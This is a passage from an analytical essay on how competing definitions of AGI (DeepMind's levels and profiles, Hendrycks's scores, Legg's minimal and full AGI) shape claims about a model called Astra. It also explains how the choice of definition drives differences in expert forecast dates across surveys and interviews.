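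In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. OpenAI would continue to share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure hadn't changed.

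Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI trigger from their contract on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and OpenAI's payments until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter at the September briefing asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the contract no longer depended on it and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

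Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the new contract and "Welcome to the AGI era" and suggests that money explains the timing. Huxiu describes the same sequence but does not infer a motive, since companies have many reasons to simplify a contract. After the change, Brockman could make the claim in September without anyone having to check it. Under the old terms, declaring AGI could have ended OpenAI's payments, so Microsoft had a reason to dispute a declaration, and a panel would have examined the evidence.

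### Levels and profiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and several colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems on two scales, generality and performance. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot can be general but weak. Their grades compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

- **Emerging**: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
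- **Competent**: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- **Expert**: at least as good as the top 10%
- **Virtuoso**: at least as good as the top 1%
- **Superhuman**: better than everyone

Morris and colleagues grade a general system by the level of performance it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI. Under this scheme, Astra and its predecessors are all AGI of some grade, but Astra's grade is still an open question.

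The answer could depend greatly on the list of tasks, which the 2023 paper left for others to draw up. Suppose testers choose 20 tasks, and a system ranks in the top 1% on 12 of them but beats only 30% of skilled adults on the other 8. It is a Virtuoso AGI because it reaches Virtuoso level on 60% of the tasks. If the testers add five more tasks that it does badly, it reaches that level on only 12 of 25, or 48%, and drops all the way to Emerging. ARC Prize's comparison of Astra with the median player is the right kind of evidence for this scheme, but it covers only one kind of task.

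In March 2026 DeepMind published another framework, again with Legg as a co-author, that gives a system a profile instead of a grade. Testers compare the system with ordinary people on ten abilities, which Huxiu lists as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities that most lacked good ones. It judged the leading models of the time to be ahead of most people in mathematics, factual memory and recognising patterns, but behind in learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and understanding social situations.

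Astra has probably narrowed some of these gaps. It learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people needed. In an OpenAI demonstration, a user who was changing careers asked for a job-hunting website. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and delivered one without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user wanted to enter. Knowing what one doesn't know is part of metacognition, but a demonstration chosen by OpenAI can't show how often Astra does this.

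In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues made a similar list but combined the results into one score. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took the abilities on their list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores, and weighted ten areas equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

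Astra's most famous results would hardly affect its total score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics because the standard is an educated adult, not a research mathematician, so solving almost every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier would add nothing. The largest gap was in storing long-term memories, for which both models scored zero. A model with full marks in the other nine areas would reach 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues compared such a system to a person with amnesia.

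Whether Astra still has this gap depends on what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that it makes little difference whether a system stores a memory in its network or writes it down in a "scratchpad", and he was surprised by how much written notes had helped the models. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as workarounds that can hide a missing ability. A fair test would judge results, whatever the mechanism. Someone could teach Astra a job for a month and compare it with a new employee given the same training and a notebook. If the notes became too long to search, or Astra failed to apply them to slightly different cases, that would be evidence that the notes were a workaround.

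### The argument that AGI had already arrived

In early 2026, well before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already had general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main points and includes replies from other philosophers.

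Chen and colleagues informally define a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They argue that people should judge machines the way they judge one another, from conversation and problem solving, without examining anyone's brain. They add that language models now perform at expert level in many subjects, which is more than anyone requires of another person to consider them intelligent.

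Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, a giant table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and a machine that looked up its answers there would not be intelligent. Maudlin also defended treating people and machines differently, because engineers built these systems to produce humanlike text. Similarly, someone who knows that a shop sells convincing wax fruit shouldn't trust a quick glance at an apple there.

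The lookup table shows that behaviour and intelligence are different things, but we can conclude little from it about any real machine. If each word could be one of 10,000, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a machine that fits in a building and answers well must be doing something other than looking up stored replies. Maudlin answered that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question under dispute.

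Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the authors' argument. They start with the tasks humans can do, yet when critics say that some of those tasks need a body, they call the objection anthropocentric, arguing that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Story replied that such an alien might well be intelligent without meeting their original definition, which requires being able to do almost everything a human can.

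Will Conner thought Chen and colleagues had also too quickly dismissed the possibility that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. They say that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent, but Conner wanted an argument for this, not just an example. The example fits definitions that measure how well a system achieves goals somebody else sets, like Legg and Hutter's, but Voss asked for a system that directs its own learning.

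The effect of the definition is clearest in the argument about learning. Critics object that language models need vastly more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled, but Chollet and Wang both define intelligence by how a system acquires skill, so by their definitions the faster learner is more intelligent.

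The pioneers of AGI disagree along the same lines. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) spoke to several researchers after Astra's release. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that AGI came with the first large language models, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that users can ask an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read less, but would still learn and reason better. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. By his old definition, a machine's ability to do everything he can do would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

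### Too uneven for a single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects the idea that machines progress in a straight line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. It builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider notes that AGI in the strict sense, a machine whose performance on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's, may never exist, because engineers would have to make a chatbot worse at many things to build it.

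Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Goertzel did, by the range of goals and environments a system can handle. But they argue that nobody can turn all those abilities into one number without making arbitrary choices. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give a very different score.

They draw two conclusions, one for each side of the argument over Astra. The first is that a bizarre mistake doesn't disprove general intelligence. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle after changes to the image too small for people to see, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The second is that an excellent score on one kind of task doesn't prove broad ability, even if the same score would be a good sign in a human. People who do well on IQ tests tend to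 do well at other mental tasks, but a machine's abilities may not go together in the same way. The same caution applies to Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

Their argument rules out a precise ranking of every possible mind, but it still allows practical judgements. An employer can set a minimum score for each ability a job requires, without adding the scores together. A delivery company, for example, can require both safe driving and accurate map reading, and reject a system that reads maps perfectly but drives badly. DeepMind's ten-part profile allows this kind of judgement, whereas the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme can hide a serious weakness.

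Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep outperforming AI in some areas, because AI's architecture is so different. That prediction doesn't follow from the difficulty of measuring intelligence on one scale, since a machine could think very differently from people and still outperform them at everything they care about.

### Who chooses the tasks

If there is no neutral way to weigh abilities, somebody has to decide which ones matter. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that this decision is always partly political. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. "Health" is another example, because a doctor who calls a patient healthy both describes the patient's body and judges its condition to be good.

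Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgements throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Under that definition, looking after a child may count when a nanny is paid to do it but not when a parent does it for free. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. DeepMind's levels include tasks that people value for reasons other than money, but they leave out physical work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that exclusion hard to explain, since physical tasks are no harder to test. The exclusion makes a large difference to whether Astra counts as AGI, because Astra can plan a kitchen but can't install one.

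Morris and colleagues presented their levels as a common language for comparing models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that a common language still has to include some abilities and leave out others, and that companies may then build for the abilities it includes. They don't consider these value judgements a flaw, but they want people to state them openly and give the public a say in them, because otherwise a few large companies are likely to decide. Huxiu observes that the best-known definitions mostly come from people who are trying to build AGI and will be judged by those definitions.

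The choice of tasks doesn't determine the results, however. Whether a definition should include childcare depends on values, but people with opposite politics can watch the same trial to see whether a robot can calm a crying baby. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason to ask who picked Astra's tests, and when, but not a reason to doubt its scores. A public body could choose the tasks before companies submit their models, much as a medical board decides what doctors must know before they sit the exam. The public body would need a more specific purpose than certifying "general intelligence", though. Medical boards can agree on an exam only because they know what job the doctors will do.

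## How the definition changes the forecast date

The number of tasks a definition requires also affects when people expect AGI to arrive. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI matched ordinary people on 60 out of 100 mental tasks in 2026. Both expect it to master ten more each year until it reaches 90 in 2029, and then one more a year, because the last ten are the hardest. If one forecaster defines AGI as matching people on most of the tasks, AGI is already here. If the other requires all 100, it will arrive in 2039. Their dates are 13 years apart, though they predict the same progress.

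Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve as well as about how to define "AGI". The two disagreements often occur together, and nobody can separate them by looking only at a forecast date.

### Predictions by list members

Goertzel and Wang's deadline for their "baby" digital mind, the end of March 2002, passed without a thinking machine. But there is no agreed minimum for what a "baby" mind must be able to do, so a program that picked up a few words from visitors might have counted as one.

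When someone discussed AGI with Yudkowsky in 2014, he did not expect it within the next 20 years, or by 2034. Anyone who accepts Brockman's claim about Astra must conclude that Yudkowsky was wrong, but it is too early to judge if AGI means a machine that can do every job.

Legg made a prediction that is easier to check because he listed the abilities the system would have. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would be able to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, researchers had built rudimentary versions of each ability, but apparently nobody had combined them. In 2022, a few years later than Legg predicted, DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures and control a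 robot arm. It met most of his description, though it had no hearing.

Voss's Aigo has also had the label "proto-AGI", but a system that could only hold conversations would not qualify under Legg's list.

### The survey at the 2009 AGI conference

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people who attended the AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups. Seventeen were doing AI research.

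The survey had four milestones instead of a single date for AGI:

- passing the Turing test
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about eight years old
- doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize
- going beyond human intelligence

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 (10% chance), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%). An April 2010 blog post with the same title as the article gives two figures from its chart. About 42% of respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years, and 38% expected one to match the third-grader in that time. The blogger found this order odd, but with 21 respondents the difference is one person.

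The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass for human. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Even a fairly specific milestone can therefore refer to two different events, in this case passing the exam and matching the child's intelligence.

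The Turing test has the same ambiguity. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, 15 years before the median forecast date. That forecast was too pessimistic if respondents meant a test like this one, but any who used the test as shorthand for a mind as capable as a person's could reasonably say that GPT-4.5 was not what they had meant.

Respondents also considered what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, though some saw $1 billion because of a typing error. Most didn't think the funding would bring the dates forward by much, and several thought it would slow research down by encouraging scholars to focus on money and administration. This judgement about the pace of research now looks doubtful, because the most capable systems depend on enormous spending on chips.

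Goertzel and colleagues compared their results with two earlier polls. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, researchers estimated when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". Of those who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". In 2007 Bruce Klein, who then worked with Novamente and the Singularity Institute, ran an online poll on when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Most of his 888 respondents expected it within 50 years.

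The wording may explain part of this difference, because a machine could surpass people at science and business without simulating boredom or jealousy. But the two polls also reached very different people. The 2006 respondents were mostly academics who didn't work on AGI, while AI Impacts describes Klein's respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind. Isolating the effect of the wording would require asking similar people different questions.

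### Every task and every occupation

In a series of large surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and her colleagues randomly divided the respondents into groups and asked the groups different questions.

One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other group first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups had to estimate when machines could do the work, not when companies would replace their staff.

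The 2023 survey put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2047, according to AI Impacts, and a 50% chance of full automation of labor at 2116. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the 2116 date to argue for much longer timelines.

High-level machine intelligence and full automation are almost the same event, yet the median date for full automation was 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans operations, cuts, stitches and talks to families. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do all of these, and the same is true of any other job. Full automation therefore can't become feasible later than high-level machine intelligence.

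The two questions probably brought different things to mind. Someone thinking about tasks may picture translating a page or folding a shirt, while someone thinking about a surgeon may also remember the emergencies, difficult relatives and other parts of the job. The survey is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that forecasts differ because they concern different events. It mainly shows that people's estimates are unstable when the event is far off and hard to imagine.

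Comparing rounds of the survey is more informative. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that in 2022 Grace reused the 2016 wording and again invited researchers who had published at two leading conferences. The response rates were similar (21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022), and only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part before.

A year later, the dates for high-level machine intelligence had moved a long way:

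| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% | 2060 | 2047 |
| 90% | 2288 | 2186 |

The definition in the middle row didn't change, so it can't explain the 13-year drop. Most of the drop probably reflects a new view of how fast AI was improving, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Some may come from the sample, because the 1,714 respondents in 2023 came from a wider range of conferences and included authors from a journal.

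Other researchers have used the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" for a lower standard. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll of several groups, including attendees of the 2012 AGI conferences. The poll defined the phrase as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median date for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050. Grace's respondents gave 2047 for a machine that beats people at everything. The later group expected much more by the same time, so comparing only the dates would make it seem that expert opinion had hardly changed in a decade.

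### Legg's forecast of 2028

Legg has predicted human-level AGI for around 2028 since before the AGI list existed. He once dated the prediction to 1999, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and the amount of data in the world to grow exponentially for decades, giving people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use both. He reasoned that by the 2020s engineers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

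This argument is only about pace. It gives a reason to expect something important in the 2020s but doesn't cover what the machine will be able to do. Legg later described those abilities in several ways.

| Date of forecast | What Legg was forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
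| October 2023 | A machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | The same, now called "minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Full AGI", covering everything human minds can achieve | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

The 2009 figures come from Al Fin's blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), which quoted Legg. Al Fin argued that human intelligence is not algorithmic and that Legg's forecast was therefore probably too early.

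At the end of 2011 Legg also described his forecast as a probability curve with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. The small chance of very late dates raises the mean, so the curve implies a 50% chance by about 2027. The later dates in his forecast changed more. In 2009 he gave about a 5% chance that human-level AI would come after 2036, but in 2011 he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050.

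In 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term, because a machine would surely be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. His universal measure of intelligence, meant for any possible agent, didn't settle the matter, since its rankings depend on the choice of reference computer. He later told Patel that human intelligence in a human environment was a natural reference point, because people understand it and know how powerful it is. One could choose a reference computer that gives more weight to the kind of environment people live in.

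In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg described a test for minimal AGI. Testers would measure how people typically perform on perhaps thousands of mental tasks. A machine that failed any of these tasks would not qualify. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or more looking for something else that people can typically do and the machine can't, and could examine its internal workings to do so. If the team found nothing, Legg would call the machine AGI for most practical purposes.

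Legg's "minimal" standard is much stricter than the levels of AGI he helped to propose in 2023, which depend on how a system performs on most of a range of tasks. It could also be stricter than "minimal" suggests. If the machine had to match the median person on every task, hardly any human would pass. Someone with an even chance of reaching the median on each of ten unrelated tasks has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it on all ten. Legg's examples, such as judging which of two cars in a photograph is really bigger, suggest he means things nearly everyone can do. If so, the test is reasonable, but the testers would have to decide how common an ability must be to count as typical.

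The podcast's host, Hannah Fry, praised Legg for staying "incredibly consistent" for over a decade. Whether he has been consistent depends on which definition he had in mind in 2009. If he meant minimal AGI, his forecast hasn't moved. If he meant a machine that could do everything human minds can do, including inventing new physics, his forecast has slipped from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034.

Legg told Fry that when he asks people about their different timelines, he often finds they are using a different definition of AGI, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen. He wondered whether he should have defined the term when he suggested it.

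### Three events from one forecaster

One person's forecast dates can vary widely with the definition. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%. He and Patel used the term to mean that AI would speed up AI research so much that it produced systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He also expected that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

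Someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to learn unfamiliar games could therefore quote Erdil as expecting AGI in 2027, while someone who requires a machine that can do every job could quote him as expecting it in 2040. Both would represent his forecasts accurately, though he gave neither date for "AGI".

In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu discussed when AI could replace people who work remotely. Besiroglu said it depended on whether the AI had to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely or just most of it, and Erdil said he meant everything. Besiroglu then put his own date about five years, or 20%, earlier than Erdil's. Since they were now forecasting the same event, they disagreed only about how soon AI would get there.

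### Separating the two disagreements

Besiroglu's question works for any two forecasters. Suppose Ann predicts AGI in 2030 and Ben predicts it in 2045. Ann means a machine that can do most office work, and Ben means one that can do every job. An interviewer asks both of them about both events:

| | Most office work | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | **2030** | 2042 |
| Ben | 2033 | **2045** |

The dates in bold are the ones Ann and Ben originally gave for "AGI". They are 3 years apart on each event, so 12 of the 15 years between their AGI dates come from the definition and 3 from their views of how fast AI will improve. In real cases the gap may differ between the two events, and the split then depends on whose estimates one uses. But if two people give nearly the same date for each event, they mostly disagree about what "AGI" means.

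Many forecasts differ even when they use the same definition. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett both predicted when the US economy would grow by more than 5% a year. Erdil's median was between 2055 and 2060, and Barnett's was between 2035 and 2040. They were predicting the same statistic, so different definitions of AGI can't explain the 20-year gap. Erdil thought that common sense, physical work and acting independently over long periods would be much harder for machines than mathematics or programming, while Barnett expected faster progress.

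Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo also had the same event in mind in their November debate, where Erdil gave an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee, Cotra proposes an unusually clear milestone, the point at which AI systems could keep themselves going and increase their numbers even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. The clear definition lets them discuss the same robots and factories, though it can't settle their dispute.

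The check also works on one person's forecasts over time. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He brought the date forward mainly because he thought AI would soon match the best AI researchers and then speed up its own development, not because he had chosen an easier target.

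Erdil also seems to have changed his mind about pace. His 2040 date for full automation is at least 15 years earlier than the date he had given for 5% growth. Full automation is the more demanding event, and faster growth would probably follow soon after it.

Two people can also give similar dates but disagree, because they define AGI differently. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, which is close to Legg's date of 2028. But Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which suggests that he means something more like Legg's full AGI. If so, he expects it several years earlier than Legg did in 2025.

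Forecasters can improve their estimates of pace by checking old predictions of clearly defined events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months. These results are a good reason to move a slow forecast of a specific ability earlier, but they don't help forecasters decide whether that ability amounts to AGI.

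### People who would not give a date

Some experts have refused to forecast human-level AI. Pat Hayes, a former president of the main American association for AI, said he considered the question unanswerable because he didn't think the common notion of human-level intelligence was meaningful. William Uther thought the term was not well defined, and Alan Bundy thought the concept was not well formed.

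MIRI, which collected these replies, disagreed, but its own example of self-driving cars shows why the three had a point. Someone who predicted in 1990 that cars would drive themselves by 1995 could have claimed success, because in 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the way. A critic could have replied that driverless cars still struggled with snow in 2013, and more evidence about the cars would not have settled the argument.

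Engineers could measure how often a car had an accident or got stuck, and a forecaster could have predicted those figures without defining "self-driving car." Similarly, someone who shares Hayes's doubts about human-level intelligence can still predict when a machine will do a particular job as well as the people who now do it.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that a vague target does no harm while it is far away, but that the vagueness matters more as the target gets closer. Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI illustrates this. A student who started a four-year degree in 2009 would have graduated in 2013, long before either kind was due. A student who started in 2026 will graduate in 2030, after Legg's date for minimal AGI but before his dates for full AGI. Career advice for the second student therefore depends on the difference between the two kinds.

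Irving's point holds when the gap between the possible targets is small compared with how far away they are, but the gap isn't always small. In 2009, GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test was 16 years away, and full automation was 31 years away if Erdil's median is right. A 35-year-old choosing a new career then would have had good reason to ask which one a forecaster meant, because the first came mid-career and the second would come around retirement age.
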